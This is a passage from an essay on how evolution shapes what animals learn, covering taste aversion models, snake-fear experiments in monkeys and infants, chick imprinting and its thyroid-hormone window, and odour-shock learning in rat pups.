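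The experiment answers the charge of circularity well, because Dunlap and Stephens chose the flies' evolutionary history first and the ease of learning followed from it. It also shows that differences of this kind can be inherited. It does not show that reliability shaped rats, although that now seems a more reasonable guess. The experiment also lacks Garcia's crossover. Quinine was the only punishment, so flies that learned more about odour might have done so whatever the odour predicted. Nobody can test this in the same flies, because Dunlap's laboratory lost its evolved populations when it shut down during the pandemic, according to its page about the *experimental evolution of cognition*.

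### Why each pair needs its own learning rate

The difference between a generally noticeable cue and a selective one is easier to see in a formula. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published what became the standard rule for this sort of learning. On each trial, the strength of the association between cue i and consequence j changes by

ΔVᵢ = αᵢ βⱼ (λⱼ − ΣV)

The symbols have the following meanings:

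- Vᵢ is the strength of the association for cue i, which here means how strongly the animal avoids it, and ΔVᵢ is the change in Vᵢ on one trial.
- αᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how noticeable the cue is.
- βⱼ, between 0 and 1, is how quickly the consequence produces learning.
- λⱼ is the greatest total strength the consequence can support, and is larger for a worse punishment.
- ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present on that trial.

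The term in brackets is the animal's surprise. When the cues already predict the full punishment, this term is zero and learning stops. Byrnes's spider predictor works nearly the same way, but has a single learning rate for everything.

Now apply the rule to Garcia's rats. All of them experienced the taste (T) together with the light and noise (L), so the bracket was the same for both cues on every trial. The rats that became ill learned more about the taste, which requires

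α_T β_illness > α_L β_illness, and so α_T > α_L.

The shocked rats learned more about the light and noise, which requires

α_T β_shock < α_L β_shock, and so α_T < α_L.

No numbers can satisfy both conditions. The rule works again if we replace the product αᵢβⱼ with a table of associability that has a single number κᵢⱼ for each pair of cue and consequence. The entry for taste and illness is high, and the entry for light and illness is low. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* treats preparedness similarly, with evolution tuning a shared learning mechanism to pick up some kinds of information better than others.

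Suppose two animals drink sweet water beside a flashing light five times and become equally ill each time, so λ is 1 for both. The first has a table like a rat's, while the second relies on its eyes, as a quail does to some extent. The numbers are invented.

| | κ for taste and illness | κ for light and illness | Aversion to taste after five trials | Aversion to light after five trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
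| First animal | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Second animal | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.76 |

On the first trial, the first animal's aversion to the taste rises from 0 to 0.30 and its aversion to the light from 0 to 0.05. The total is now 0.35, so the bracket shrinks to 0.65. On the second trial, aversion to the taste therefore grows by 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.195 and aversion to the light by 0.05 × 0.65 ≈ 0.03. After five trials, both animals have a total aversion of 0.88, but it is divided differently between the taste and the light.

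More trials would not make the two animals' aversions converge. When two children differed only in how fast they learned to expect a good stew, they reached the same estimate after enough Sundays. Here the taste and the light compete for a limited total amount of aversion. The first animal's aversions settle at about 0.86 for the taste and 0.14 for the light, and the second animal's settle the other way round. The difference would fade only if the animals met each cue separately, but food usually has both a taste and a look.

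The table cannot be entirely fixed. The mice that already knew grape Kool-Aid had never been ill after drinking it, so they had no aversion to it when they were given lithium. If the entries were fixed, these mice should have learned to avoid it as fast as the others did. Flies also depart from the simple rule. In *Basic reversal-learning capacity in flies suggests rudiments of complex cognition*, flies learned that one odour went with a bitter taste, and when the experimenters switched the odours, the flies reversed their preference faster than they had first formed it. Low entries need not be zero. Domjan notes that other researchers have taught rats to avoid a taste using shock, although under very different conditions.

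So two animals that receive the same punishment for the same events can learn to avoid different things. Punishment is still necessary, since neither animal in the example would have acquired any aversion without the illness, and it determines how strong the total aversion can become. But the table determines which cue the animal comes to avoid, and that influence is separate from reward unless a defender of the compact-reward proposal can count the table as part of the reward function.

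## Monkeys and infants: attention to snakes and the learning of fear

Rhesus monkeys raised in the wild are terrified of snakes, but most raised in a laboratory will calmly reach over a toy snake to get a treat. In the 1980s the psychologist Susan Mineka and her colleagues at the University of Wisconsin suspected that wild monkeys learn this fear by watching other monkeys, because few would survive learning it from a venomous bite. They let laboratory monkeys watch a wild-reared monkey panic at a snake. After about eight minutes of watching, the observers were almost as frightened as the monkey they had watched, and their fear had not faded three months later.

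Perhaps these monkeys would learn to fear anything that scared another monkey, or perhaps they were especially ready to learn about snakes, much as Garcia's rats were especially ready to link tastes with illness. Because observers learn more from a more frightened monkey, a fair test had to show the same display of terror at a snake and at something harmless. A real monkey would not panic at a flower, so Mineka and Michael Cook used edited video.

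### The edited films

Cook and Mineka (1989) describe two of these experiments in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*. They filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy snake, then replaced the snakes in the footage with other objects. In one version the monkey appeared terrified of a smaller toy snake, and in the other it reacted in exactly the same way to silk flowers. Both versions also showed the monkey calmly reaching over wooden blocks.

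The first experiment used 22 laboratory-reared monkeys as observers, none of which had ever seen a snake or a flower. One group watched the snake films and the other watched the flower films, with two films per session and 12 sessions over three or four weeks. Each film contained six one-minute displays of fear, so every monkey had the chance to see 144 of them. Before and after the sessions, the experimenters put a toy snake or silk flowers in an open box with food on a ledge behind it. They timed how long each monkey took to reach over the box for the food and counted signs of distress, such as grimacing or retreating to the back of the cage.

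Before the films, both groups reached over the objects quickly. Afterward, the snake group took longer to reach over a toy snake than over a block and showed more distress. The flower group still reached over the flowers as readily as over the blocks, even though the flowers were much brighter than the snakes, at least to human eyes.

In the second experiment, 20 monkeys watched films of another monkey with a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. One group saw a monkey that seemed afraid of the crocodile and calm with the rabbit, and the other group saw the reverse. The first group learned to fear the crocodile. The second group learned to fear neither toy, and its distress at the rabbit fell. Both groups had seen the crocodile and a frightened monkey equally often, so the films had not simply made the monkeys more nervous around reptiles.

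Monkeys might still be unable to learn much about flowers from a screen. Cook and Mineka tested this in an experiment published in 1990, which Ohman and Mineka (2001) describe in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*. The same images of snakes and flowers now signaled when food was available, and the monkeys learned about the flowers as readily as about the snakes. If snakes were merely easier to notice, the monkeys should have learned about them more readily in both tasks. The pattern is less striking than Garcia's crossover, because the monkeys did not learn about flowers more readily than snakes in the food task.

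The psychologist Graham Davey objected in 1995 that the monkeys on film had really been reacting to snakes. Some monkeys have different alarm reactions for different predators, so the monkeys watching may have recognised a reaction to snakes and seen no reason to apply it to flowers. Ohman and Mineka answer that nobody has found such distinct reactions in rhesus monkeys, and that if they were inborn, they would strengthen the evolutionary argument. The crocodile result also weakens the objection a little, because the films taught fear of a crocodile using a reaction to a snake, although that reaction could have meant "reptile" rather than "snake".

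More awkwardly, the screen blocked the experimenters' view, so they could not measure how long each monkey watched. They had the impression that the monkeys paid less attention in later sessions. The monkeys that saw flowers may therefore have watched less closely than the ones that saw snakes.

### A readiness to fear or a readiness to notice

Ohman and Mineka explain the results by proposing a fear module, a partly independent brain system, centred on the amygdala, that evolved to deal with threats to survival. In their account, it responds to some stimuli more readily than others, works automatically, resists conscious control and has its own neural circuitry. It makes fear of snakes unusually easy to learn and hard to lose, but need not make every animal afraid of them from birth.

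Vanessa LoBue and Judy DeLoache, who study children, developed an explanation that relies more on the visual system. People and monkeys notice snakes quickly, perhaps because of their shape or the way they move. When something frightening happens near a snake, the learner is therefore likely to be looking at the snake, and comes to fear it through ordinary learning.

In the debate over Turner's argument that genes cannot hardwire most fears and values, Kaj Sotala said that psychologists had moved from the idea of a fear system biased towards snakes and spiders to the idea of a sensory system that pays extra attention to shapes like theirs. This fits Turner's argument well, because genes could build a crude shape detector near the eyes without having to locate the learned concept of a snake.

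A small change to the learning rule used for Byrnes's spider predictor shows what attention can do by itself. Suppose an animal notices a cue on a fraction p of occasions and learns about it only then. On average, each event changes V, the fear it has learned, by

ΔV = p × α × (fright − V)

where α is the learning rate and the fright is 1 if something bad happens and 0 if nothing does. Starting from no fear, after n frightening events the average is

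V = 1 − (1 − pα)ⁿ

Suppose α is 0.2 and the animal notices snakes 90% of the time and flowers 30% of the time. After ten frights with each, its fear is 0.86 for snakes and 0.46 for flowers. Again, the same punishment leads to different values because the animal's attention differs.

But p alone cannot make the animal fear snakes. If nothing frightening ever happens, V stays at 0 however often the animal looks at a snake, and if a snake reliably comes with food, the same bias helps the animal learn to like snakes. An attention bias increases how often the animal learns from its encounters, but what happens in them determines whether it learns fear, liking or indifference. The bias can even speed up the loss of fear. After ten more encounters in which nothing happens, the fear of snakes in this example falls to 0.12 and the fear of flowers only to 0.25, because the animal notices more of the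 harmless snakes.

The two explanations therefore make different predictions:

| Situation | If a fear system favours snakes | If only attention favours snakes |
|---|---|---|
| A snake signals food | No special advantage over a flower | Faster learning than with a flower |
| The learner notices a snake and a flower equally well when frightened | More fear of the snake | Equal fear of both |
| Many harmless encounters follow | Fear of the snake fades slowly | Fear of the snake fades at least as fast as other fears |

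Both accounts predict that people and monkeys will spot snakes quickly. Ohman and Mineka themselves report that people rapidly pick out snakes and spiders in a crowded picture, so fast detection alone is not evidence for one account over the other.

The monkey experiments support a fear system on the first prediction, because snakes had no advantage as signals for food. Even if a monkey noticed the flowers in only one display out of twenty, the formula gives it a fear of 0.76 after 144 displays, yet the real monkeys showed no significant fear. That figure depends on an invented learning rate, and a bored monkey may have stopped watching altogether, but inattention would have to be nearly complete to explain the result. The attention account could also explain the experiments if snakes hold a monkey's attention mainly when it is already frightened, but an attention bias that switches on with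 fear is close to being part of a fear system.

### What babies do when they see a snake

Laboratory monkeys are useful because experimenters know the animals have never encountered a snake. Babies are the closest human equivalent, although many have seen snakes in picture books.

In 2008, LoBue and DeLoache asked three- to five-year-olds and adults to find the odd picture out in a grid of nine on a touchscreen. Both age groups found a snake among flowers faster than a flower among snakes, and this was true even of people who were not afraid of snakes. In a later study, babies aged 8 to 14 months turned towards a picture of a snake faster than towards one of a flower. Masahiro Shibasaki and Nobuyuki Kawai reported the same advantage for snakes in three laboratory-reared macaques, so the visual bias does not seem to depend on having learned that snakes are dangerous.

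In 2009 DeLoache and LoBue tested whether babies associate snakes with fear. Babies of 9 and 10 months reacted no differently to silent films of snakes than to films of other animals. When the researchers added a voice, babies between 7 and 18 months old looked longer at the snakes if the voice sounded frightened than if it sounded happy. They did not do this with the other animals, or when they saw still photographs instead of films.

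Babies' matching of snakes with frightened voices is better evidence for a fear system than fast detection of snakes, because it concerns fear in particular. It is not conclusive, since a frightened voice may simply make a baby alert and keep it looking at whatever is most eye-catching. It is also puzzling that the babies needed to see movement, because the toy snakes in Cook and Mineka's monkey experiments lay still. Cook and Mineka saw this as a problem for theories that sliminess or sudden movement makes an animal easy to fear, and admitted they could not say how a monkey recognises a snake it has never met.

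Cat Thrasher and LoBue tested the fear explanation more directly in 2016. They showed six- to nine-month-old babies films of a snake or an elephant, paired with a frightened or happy voice, and measured how strongly the babies startled. People startle more when they are afraid, so a baby frightened by the snake should have startled more strongly. The babies startled fastest while watching the snake with the frightened voice, but they startled less strongly, and their heart rates were lowest with the snakes. A slowing heart usually goes with close attention, so the babies seem to have been absorbed by the snake rather than scared of it.

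In 2017, Stefanie Hoehl and her colleagues measured six-month-olds' pupils as they looked at pictures. The babies' pupils widened more for spiders than for flowers. They also widened more for snakes than for fish, but only in a second experiment where each baby saw only snakes or only fish. The researchers took this as a sign of an evolved readiness to learn these fears. Wider pupils show arousal, which is slightly more than attention, but people's pupils also widen at things they enjoy, so the finding doesn't show that the babies were afraid.

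From early on, babies tend to look at snakes quickly and with some excitement, but nobody has found that they dislike snakes before they learn to. A baby with this tendency could either reach for a snake or crawl away from it.

### Pictures and electric shocks

If people have a special fear system, it should also show up when adults learn to associate snakes with danger. According to *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning*, Seligman's preparedness idea predicts that people should learn such associations quickly, lose them more slowly than others, and keep them even when someone tells them the danger is over.

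Arne Ohman and his colleagues in Sweden began testing this in the 1970s. They showed volunteers pictures of snakes or spiders, or of flowers, mushrooms or houses, and gave them uncomfortable electric shocks after some of the pictures. They measured the rise in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweating. People quickly learned to respond to both kinds of picture. When the shocks stopped, the response to flowers soon disappeared, but the response to snakes and spiders persisted, even in people who had received only one shock.

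In a further experiment, the pictures signaled volunteers to get ready for a reaction-time task instead of a shock. This time, the response to flowers and mushrooms lasted longer than the response to snakes and spiders. Snakes and spiders therefore had an advantage with shocks and a disadvantage with the task, the kind of crossover Garcia found in rats. Critics replied that the volunteers showed little sign of learning during the reaction-time version, so its later effect was hard to interpret.

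Adults have also heard a great deal about snakes, so researchers tried to separate evolution from culture by comparing snakes with modern dangers. Responses to snakes and spiders outlasted responses to electrical outlets in one experiment, and responses to snakes outlasted responses to guns in another. In a third, a gun pointed at the viewer and followed by a loud noise worked about as well as a snake followed by a shock. Ohman and Mineka argue that volunteers were already wary of the pointed gun, and that the noise heightened this wariness without teaching them much. They also concede that skin conductance reflects attention and general arousal as well as fear. This makes it a poor way to tell a fear system from an attention bias.

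In 2018 Åhs and colleagues reviewed 32 experiments, with 1,887 participants in all, on whether responses to snakes and spiders are harder to lose. Ten supported the idea and 22 did not. The reviewers concluded that preparedness does not explain where specific phobias come from.

Del Giudice replied with a commentary and reanalysis, *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*. The review had counted an experiment as supportive if its critical test was statistically significant, and in most of the studies that test was an interaction, a difference between two differences. Such tests need many participants, and these experiments had 59 on average, usually split into groups, so a small but real effect would often fail to reach significance. If there were no effect and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, one or two of the 32 experiments should have succeeded.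 Ten did, which would happen by luck about twice in a million times. Researchers publish successes more readily than failures, which could account for some of the ten. The count is good evidence that the effect in people is weak or fragile, but not that it is absent.

Newer experiments have weakened the case further. In one set, experimenters told people that no more shocks would follow, and their learned responses to snakes and spiders then declined as much as their responses to guns. A prepared fear should have resisted the instruction. McClay et al. (2020) contrast preparedness with recent work suggesting that fear learning favours whatever is merely relevant to the learner. Other researchers have found, for example, that people also link shocks unusually readily with pictures of babies' faces. Our ancestors had no need to fear babies, but people do pay attention to them, so this result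 fits the attention account better than a system for recognising ancient threats.

Children don't clearly repeat the monkeys' pattern either. Askew, Dunne and colleagues (2013), in *Stimulus fear-relevance and the vicarious learning pathway to childhood fears*, showed children aged 6 to 11 pictures of flowers, caterpillars, snakes and other animals, some of them beside frightened faces. The children became more fearful of whatever had appeared with a frightened face, and the kind of animal or plant made little difference. Unlike the monkeys, which had only the film to learn from, a six-year-old already knows something about snakes and flowers and expects a frightened adult to have a reason.

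The monkey experiments remain the best evidence that primates learn to fear snakes more readily than harmless things, but they were done in one laboratory with a handful of toys. Cook and Mineka thought a stronger test would compare the monkeys with primates whose ancestors lived without predatory snakes. If those primates learned to fear flowers as easily as snakes, the difference between them and the monkeys would be hard to explain except by evolution.

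### Mice that stop running from shadows

Unlike these monkeys, mice are born with an escape response to a visual threat, a dark shape that expands overhead. In *Overwriting an instinct* (February 2025), Mederos, Blakely and colleagues used an expanding dark disc to show how mice can learn to stop running from it.

Mice that could reach a shelter often kept running from the disc for several sessions. The researchers therefore blocked the way to the shelter with a barrier and showed the mice a series of discs, each darker than the last. Nothing bad followed. When the researchers removed the barrier, the mice rarely ran, even from the darkest disc.

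The team then used light to switch off certain visual areas of the cortex. Untrained mice still escaped as usual, so the instinct did not need these areas. Mice could not learn to stay put if the areas were off during training, but switching them off after training made no difference. The lasting change was in a deeper region, the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus, which can inhibit the brainstem circuit for escape. Trained mice ran from the disc again when the researchers silenced this region and stayed put again when the silencing stopped, so learning had inhibited the original circuit without removing it.

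An inborn reaction therefore need not fix an animal's behavior for life. The experiment measured running, so it doesn't show whether the trained mice still found the disc unpleasant. It is also weak evidence about whether people or monkeys could lose their interest in snakes, because the mice had an inborn response to unlearn, while laboratory monkeys start out with no strong fear of snakes and babies mostly just pay attention to them.

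In 1986, Mineka and Cook tested whether harmless experience can prevent monkeys from developing a fear of snakes. They let laboratory monkeys watch calm monkeys with snakes before showing them a frightened one. Most of the laboratory monkeys did not become afraid.

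## Chicks: attachment learned in a short window

First encounters matter even more for a newly hatched chick than for a laboratory monkey, which usually never learns to fear snakes if it first meets them in calm company. In filial imprinting, a chick or duckling in its first days follows the first conspicuous moving object it sees, learns what the object looks like and from then on prefers it to other things. The object is normally the mother, but in a laboratory it is often a rotating red box with a light inside. Douglas Spalding described imprinting in the nineteenth century, and Konrad Lorenz later made it famous.

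Imprinting involves several processes that overlap in time. Certain sights attract the chick before it has learned anything, a separate system learns to recognize a particular object, and a hormone helps determine when that learning can start. A gene that altered any of these processes could change what the chick becomes attached to.

### A preference for heads

In the 1980s the neuroscientist Gabriel Horn and his colleagues at Cambridge were studying the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM), a small region of the chick's forebrain. They had found that it changes when a chick imprints. According to *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019), a survey of their experiments showed that damage to the IMM eliminated chicks' attachment to a coloured box or cylinder, but only partly removed attachment to a stuffed jungle fowl, the presumed ancestor of the domestic hen.

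Horn, Mark Johnson and others concluded that chicks have an unlearned attraction to some feature of the stuffed fowl. They took the fowl apart and showed inexperienced chicks the pieces in various arrangements. The attraction depended on the head and neck, and later work narrowed it down to the normal arrangement of the eyes and mouth. Inexperienced chicks will also approach a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, a predator, so the preference is not specific to hens. McCabe suggests that this crude preference could still help a lost chick if hens outnumber polecats where it lives.

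Chicks also need some experience to develop the head preference. A chick left undisturbed in a dark incubator does not develop it, but light, a hen's call or a little handling between about 10 and 40 hours after hatching is enough. So the preference is innate in the sense that it develops without the chick seeing a head, but not in the sense that it develops without any experience. Lehrman accused Lorenz of missing this distinction.

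Giorgio Vallortigara's group in Italy has since found that newly hatched chicks are also drawn to movement that looks alive. The chicks favour objects that start moving by themselves, change speed or point in the direction they are travelling, and dots that move like the joints of a walking animal. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* adds that chicks are drawn to the colour red, which is prominent on a hen's head. Nobody has established how far the movement cues lead to attachment, since, as McCabe points out, a chick might also approach a moving object to eat it.

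Some of these preferences appear alongside imprinting. Miura, Aoki and colleagues (2018), in *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference*, trained chicks with a rotating red toy, which moves nothing like an animal. Such training brings out a preference for the walking dots, but only in the first few days after hatching. The toy cannot have taught the chicks how animals walk, so it must have triggered a preference that was ready to develop.

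### Where the chick stores its mother

If a surgeon removes the IMM from both sides of the brain before training, the chick does not imprint. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reports that after four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed fowl, a normal chick prefers it to another with similar plumage, while a chick without the IMM cannot tell the two apart. Such a chick may still approach a hen, but it cannot pick out its own mother.

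The drug DSP4, which depletes the neurotransmitter noradrenaline, also separates the two processes, impairing imprinting at doses that leave the head preference in place. But surgery and the drug both damage learning and spare the inborn preference, so the preference may simply be harder to disrupt. Damage that removed the preference but spared learning would be better evidence for separate circuits. Some findings hint at other tissue on which the inborn preferences might depend. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* links the motion cues to a forebrain area called the lateral septum, and *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress* reports that regions resembling the mammalian amygdala respond to hens but not to scrambled pictures of hens. But activity in a region does not prove that the preference depends on it.

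An experiment that used electrical pulses in place of an object provides evidence that the IMM stores what the chick learns. Researchers stimulated the IMM for five hours, at either 1.5 or 4.5 pulses a second. When the chicks later saw one light flashing at each rate, they approached the one that matched the pulses they had received. Stimulating two visual areas of the forebrain instead had no such effect.

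The memory also needs sleep. Researchers score imprinting as the percentage of a chick's approach activity directed at the familiar object, so 50 means no preference and 100 means complete preference. In one experiment, all the chicks trained with a red box for two hours. Some could rest in the dark from 5 to 11 hours after training began, and then a slowly turning wheel disturbed them for the next six hours. The others were disturbed first and could rest afterwards. The first group scored 85 on average and the second 56, which is no clear preference.

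### What opens the window

In 2012 Shinji Yamaguchi and his colleagues traced the start of imprinting to T3, a thyroid hormone. The thyroid releases a precursor, T4, into the blood, and an enzyme in the walls of the brain's blood vessels converts it into T3. T3 in the brain peaks around hatching, and training increases it further. Chicks that had imprinted had 1.7 times as much T3 as chicks kept in the dark.

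Yamaguchi's team trained the chicks with a rotating yellow Lego block and then let them choose between it and a red one. A drug that blocks the enzyme impaired imprinting. Injecting T3 overcame the drug's effect, but injecting T4 did not, as expected if the chick needs the converted hormone. *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching* found that interfering with the hormone's production inside the egg also impedes imprinting.

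Chicks kept in the dark could imprint for the first three days after hatching, but not on day 4. Researchers then tried to reopen this window with injections.

| T3 injection | Training with the block | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 4 | No attachment |
| Day 4 | Day 4, half an hour later | Strong attachment |
| Day 6 | Day 6, half an hour later | Strong attachment |
| Day 8 | Day 8, half an hour later | No clear effect |
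| Day 1 | Day 8 | Attachment |
| Day 4 | Day 8 | Attachment |

Injecting T3 on day 8 was too late to allow imprinting that day, but an injection a week earlier did allow it. The hormone has a half-life of about an hour and a half in chicks, so the earlier dose must have left the blood long before day 8. A brief dose at the right age therefore leaves the brain able to learn for days. By day 8, something other than a shortage of T3 must also prevent imprinting, but the team could not identify it.

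Caffeine injected into the IMM on day 4 did not reopen the window, so T3 does more than wake the chicks up. Dopamine, which carries training signals in many animals, did not reopen it either. T3 also affects other learning. Chicks given it on day 1 were better on day 4 at learning that pecking a blue bead brought water and pecking a green one did not. *Perihatch surge of thyroid hormone drives cognitive flexibility in newborn chicks* likewise found that imprinted chicks coped better than others when the rules of a task changed. T3 acts on a learning parameter as well as on when attachment is learned.

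### What closes it

Chicks usually imprint within 24 to 48 hours of hatching, according to *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3*, but the window can stay open for a few more days if they find nothing suitable to imprint on. Learning itself is therefore much of what closes the window. Keeping a chick in the dark delays the closing but doesn't prevent it, as Yamaguchi's four-day-old chicks demonstrate.

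A computer model that Patrick Bateson and Horn published in 1994 shows how learning itself could end the window, without an internal timer. In the model, units that detect features such as colour and shape connect to recognition units, which inhibit one another and connect in turn to a unit that makes the chick approach. When the first object appears, whichever recognition unit happens to be most active responds to it and suppresses the others, and its connections to that object's features grow stronger. By the time a second object appears, the first already has strong connections leading to approach, and the second has to compete with them.

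The closing of the window may affect what a chick approaches more than what it can learn. An imprinted chick avoids unfamiliar objects, so it has little chance to learn about them, but researchers can overcome this with longer exposure. Chicks that first imprinted on a green ball came to prefer a blue one after spending long enough with it, and vice versa, though the first attachment tended to return after three days of isolation. Yamaguchi's team found that imprinting on one object on day 1 helped chicks imprint on another on day 4, when chicks without earlier training could not imprint.

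### Choosing a mate

Early experience can also influence which mates an animal later prefers, an effect biologists call sexual imprinting. Japanese quail prefer mates that look slightly different from the birds they grew up with, and they choose first cousins over nestmates, so early familiarity can reduce attraction as well as increase it. Domestic chickens also prefer slight novelty, but McCabe reports that they don't develop this preference if they lose the IMM shortly after hatching. This suggests that the two kinds of imprinting rely partly on the same memory.

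In the best-known experiment in mammals, published in 1998, Keith Kendrick and his colleagues gave newborn lambs to goat mothers and newborn kids to sheep mothers. The young animals grew up in mixed groups, so they also met their own species. As adults, the males strongly preferred to socialise and mate with females of their foster mother's species, and they still did after three years of living only with their own species. Fostering affected the females less, and their preferences moved back towards their own species within a year or two.

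The young animals had both species around them, so mere exposure to sheep or goats cannot explain the result, and something about the relationship with the mother must have mattered. That relationship included milk, warmth and grooming, so this is a poor test of whether reward was necessary. The sex difference is more helpful, because the same kind of upbringing had a permanent effect on one sex and a reversible effect on the other. Some inherited difference between the sexes affects how long an early preference lasts, although it could work through hormones that change what an adult finds rewarding.

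### Proxy matching

Jacob Cannell regards imprinting as the clearest example of how a genome can attach a value to a learned concept. Turner had argued that genes cannot do this because they contain no information about where in the brain the concept will be. In Cannell's account, they don't need that information because an old part of the brain contains a crude detector for something like a large moving thing that stays nearby. While the window is open, the detector and some circuit in the newer, learning part of the brain respond to the same object, and the match identifies that circuit as the one for "mother". The learned circuit then takes over from the detector, and the chick follows only its own mother. Cannell calls this proxy matching, and he thinks sexual attraction develops in much the same way.

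Byrnes worked through a version with Cannell in which the detector trains a predictor, as in his account of the fear of spiders. As the chick grows up, its attraction to an object could depend less on the detector and more on what it has learned:

attraction = (1 − m) × (match to detector) + m × (match to learned picture)

Here m rises from 0 towards 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every hen scores 0.9 on the detector. When m is 0, a chick finds its mother and a strange hen equally attractive. Later, the mother scores 1 on the learned picture and the stranger scores 0.3. With m at 0.9, the mother's total is 0.99 and the stranger's is 0.36. If the chick instead grew up with a red box that scores 0.3 on the detector and 1 on the learned picture, the box's total is 0.93, and a hen that scores 0.1 on the learned picture totals 0.18. The formula also fits the results of Horn's surgery.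 A chick that cannot form the learned picture has only the detector, so it is attracted to hens but doesn't prefer any particular one.

The detector's location is less certain. Byrnes expects it to be in the superior colliculus, called the tectum in birds. McCabe describes an experiment that found no difference in one marker of activity there between chicks that had the head preference and chicks that did not. This is only mild evidence against Byrnes, because a detector could work without changing that marker.

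Cannell cites imprinting's failures as evidence for proxy matching. Chicks may follow a person or a box, as he would expect if a crude detector responded to the wrong object while the window was open. These failures are evidence against the idea that chicks are born with a detailed picture of a hen, but they do not favour proxy matching over its rivals. Quintin Pope, Turner's collaborator, cites the same failures to support his own view that a simple circuit attaches good feelings to whatever visual features are common in the animal's early surroundings.

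When another participant in the debate raised imprinting, Turner replied that these examples depend on things the animal can directly see, hear or smell. Such cues reach the brain at predictable places, so they were always accessible to the genome. He asked what the equivalent cue would be for a concept such as "someone is cheating me", and found every candidate he could think of implausible. Cannell conceded that proxy matching is reliable only when an animal's early surroundings are fairly normal.

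Turner is right about the cues that start the process, but what the bird becomes attached to need not be a simple sensation. In an experiment that McCabe describes, ducklings spent about half an hour with a pair of objects of either the same shape or different shapes. They then chose between two new pairs, one matching and one mismatched. Ducklings that had imprinted on a matching pair preferred the new matching pair, and the others preferred the mismatched one. Genes can hardly have specified where the duckling's brain would represent "two things alike", yet that relation came to control which objects it followed. Proxy matching can therefore reach an abstract concept if a visible object exemplifies it. It helps much less with death or cheating, for which there may be no suitable object.

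### Whether imprinting needs a reward

A chick can imprint on the box just by looking at it, without being fed or warmed when it approaches. A defender of the compact-reward proposal could answer that the sight of the box is itself rewarding, and an imprinted chick will work to see it. In one experiment, chicks watched a red or yellow object and could then press pedals to see either colour. After an hour's exposure they chose the familiar colour, but after only 15 minutes they chose the new one, perhaps because a brief preference for novelty encourages a chick to see its mother from several sides.

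The defender could then describe imprinting as a short reward rule, "enjoy being near whatever you saw most of in your first days". This leaves out the most important detail, that what the chick comes to love depends on what its inborn preferences make it approach and on what is there during the window. The songbird's rule about matching its tutor has a similar gap.

Yamaguchi's injection experiments come close to comparing chicks given the same reward. Two four-day-old chicks spend the same time with the same yellow block, and only the one with extra T3 becomes attached to it. The hormone had no direct effect on the chicks' choices when they received it for the test instead of the training, so it seems to have changed what they learned rather than how much they liked the block when choosing. It may still have made them enjoy the block more during training.

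Artificial learners can also help show what imprinting requires. *Imprinting in autonomous artificial agents using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) put simulated animals together in a virtual environment and gave them a general ability to learn from reward, plus curiosity, an internal reward for exploring. They spontaneously began to imprint. This supports the compact-reward proposal, because one general reward produced something like attachment without a detector for heads.

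Real chicks learn more than artificial agents do, and from less experience. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) compared artificial agents with chicks that hatched in darkness and then lived alone for up to two weeks with a single object, visible only from a limited range of angles. The agents developed preferences that resembled imprinting, but they were far worse than the chicks at recognising the object from a new angle. *Computational origins of shape perception* (December 2025) examined how chicks learn to perceive shape from one object, by training models with no built-in knowledge of objects or space on simulations of what such chicks see. Such models can help explain how a chick recognises its mother, but recognition alone does not make the chick want to be near her.

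The psychologist Justin Wood, who raises chicks and artificial agents in matching chambers, said on Brain Inspired's *BI 173 Justin Wood* that critical periods are almost unknown in AI. He suspects that learning something early, in a window that then closes, may lay a foundation for the next stage of learning. Yamaguchi's results partly fit that idea, since chicks that had imprinted on day 1 were also quicker to learn which bead brought water.

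## Rat pups and adolescent mice: the same event teaches different values at different ages

Yamaguchi's chicks could form an attachment only if thyroid hormone reached the brain at the right age. In infant rats, age determines whether the same event teaches a pup to like something or to avoid it. A week-old pup that smells peppermint while getting a moderate electric shock will later crawl towards peppermint, but a pup a few days older will avoid it after the same treatment.

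### Peppermint and electric shocks

A newborn rat pup, its eyes and ears still closed, finds its mother and her nipples by smell. It has to learn what she smells like. If researchers scent a mother with peppermint or citral, her pups soon approach the new smell and use it to find a nipple.

Pups also learn about smells outside the nest. They later approach a new smell if it came with milk, warmth or stroking. *Developmental Neurobiology of the Rat Attachment System and Its Modulation by Stress* reports that a smell paired with a tail pinch or a shock of 0.5 milliamps becomes about as attractive as one paired with something pleasant. Santiago, Aoki and Sullivan (2017), in *From attachment to independence*, add that a smell a pup knows only from shocks will even get it to attach to a nipple, which normally requires its mother's smell.

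Regina Sullivan's laboratory has worked out much of the explanation. In *Good memories of bad events in infancy*, Sullivan, Landers and colleagues (2000) paired smells with shocks in very young and somewhat older pups. The younger pups learned to approach the smell and the older ones learned to avoid it. The amygdala also responded more strongly during training at the ages when pups learned avoidance.

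The change comes about ten days after birth, when pups begin to walk and make short trips out of the nest. According to *A comparative evaluation of the role of olfaction in attachment*, Camp and Rudy had found before Sullivan's team that pups in their first ten days respond the same way to pleasant and unpleasant events.

### The corticosterone switch

*Good memories of bad events in infancy* proposed that the amygdala might mature too late for young pups to learn avoidance. Later experiments showed that immaturity is only part of the reason. The amygdala can support this learning a few days earlier than it normally does if the pup has enough corticosterone, the rat's main stress hormone.

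For most of the first ten days of life, a pup has little corticosterone in its blood, and a shock hardly raises the level. The background level climbs gradually, and by day 10 it is high enough for the amygdala to take part in learning. From then on, a shock also raises corticosterone rapidly. *Dual Circuitry for Odor–Shock Conditioning during Infancy* (Moriceau, Wilson and colleagues, 2006) describes the hormone as switching the pup between attraction and fear through the amygdala.

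Researchers can move the switch in either direction:

| Pup | What it learns about a smell that comes with shock |
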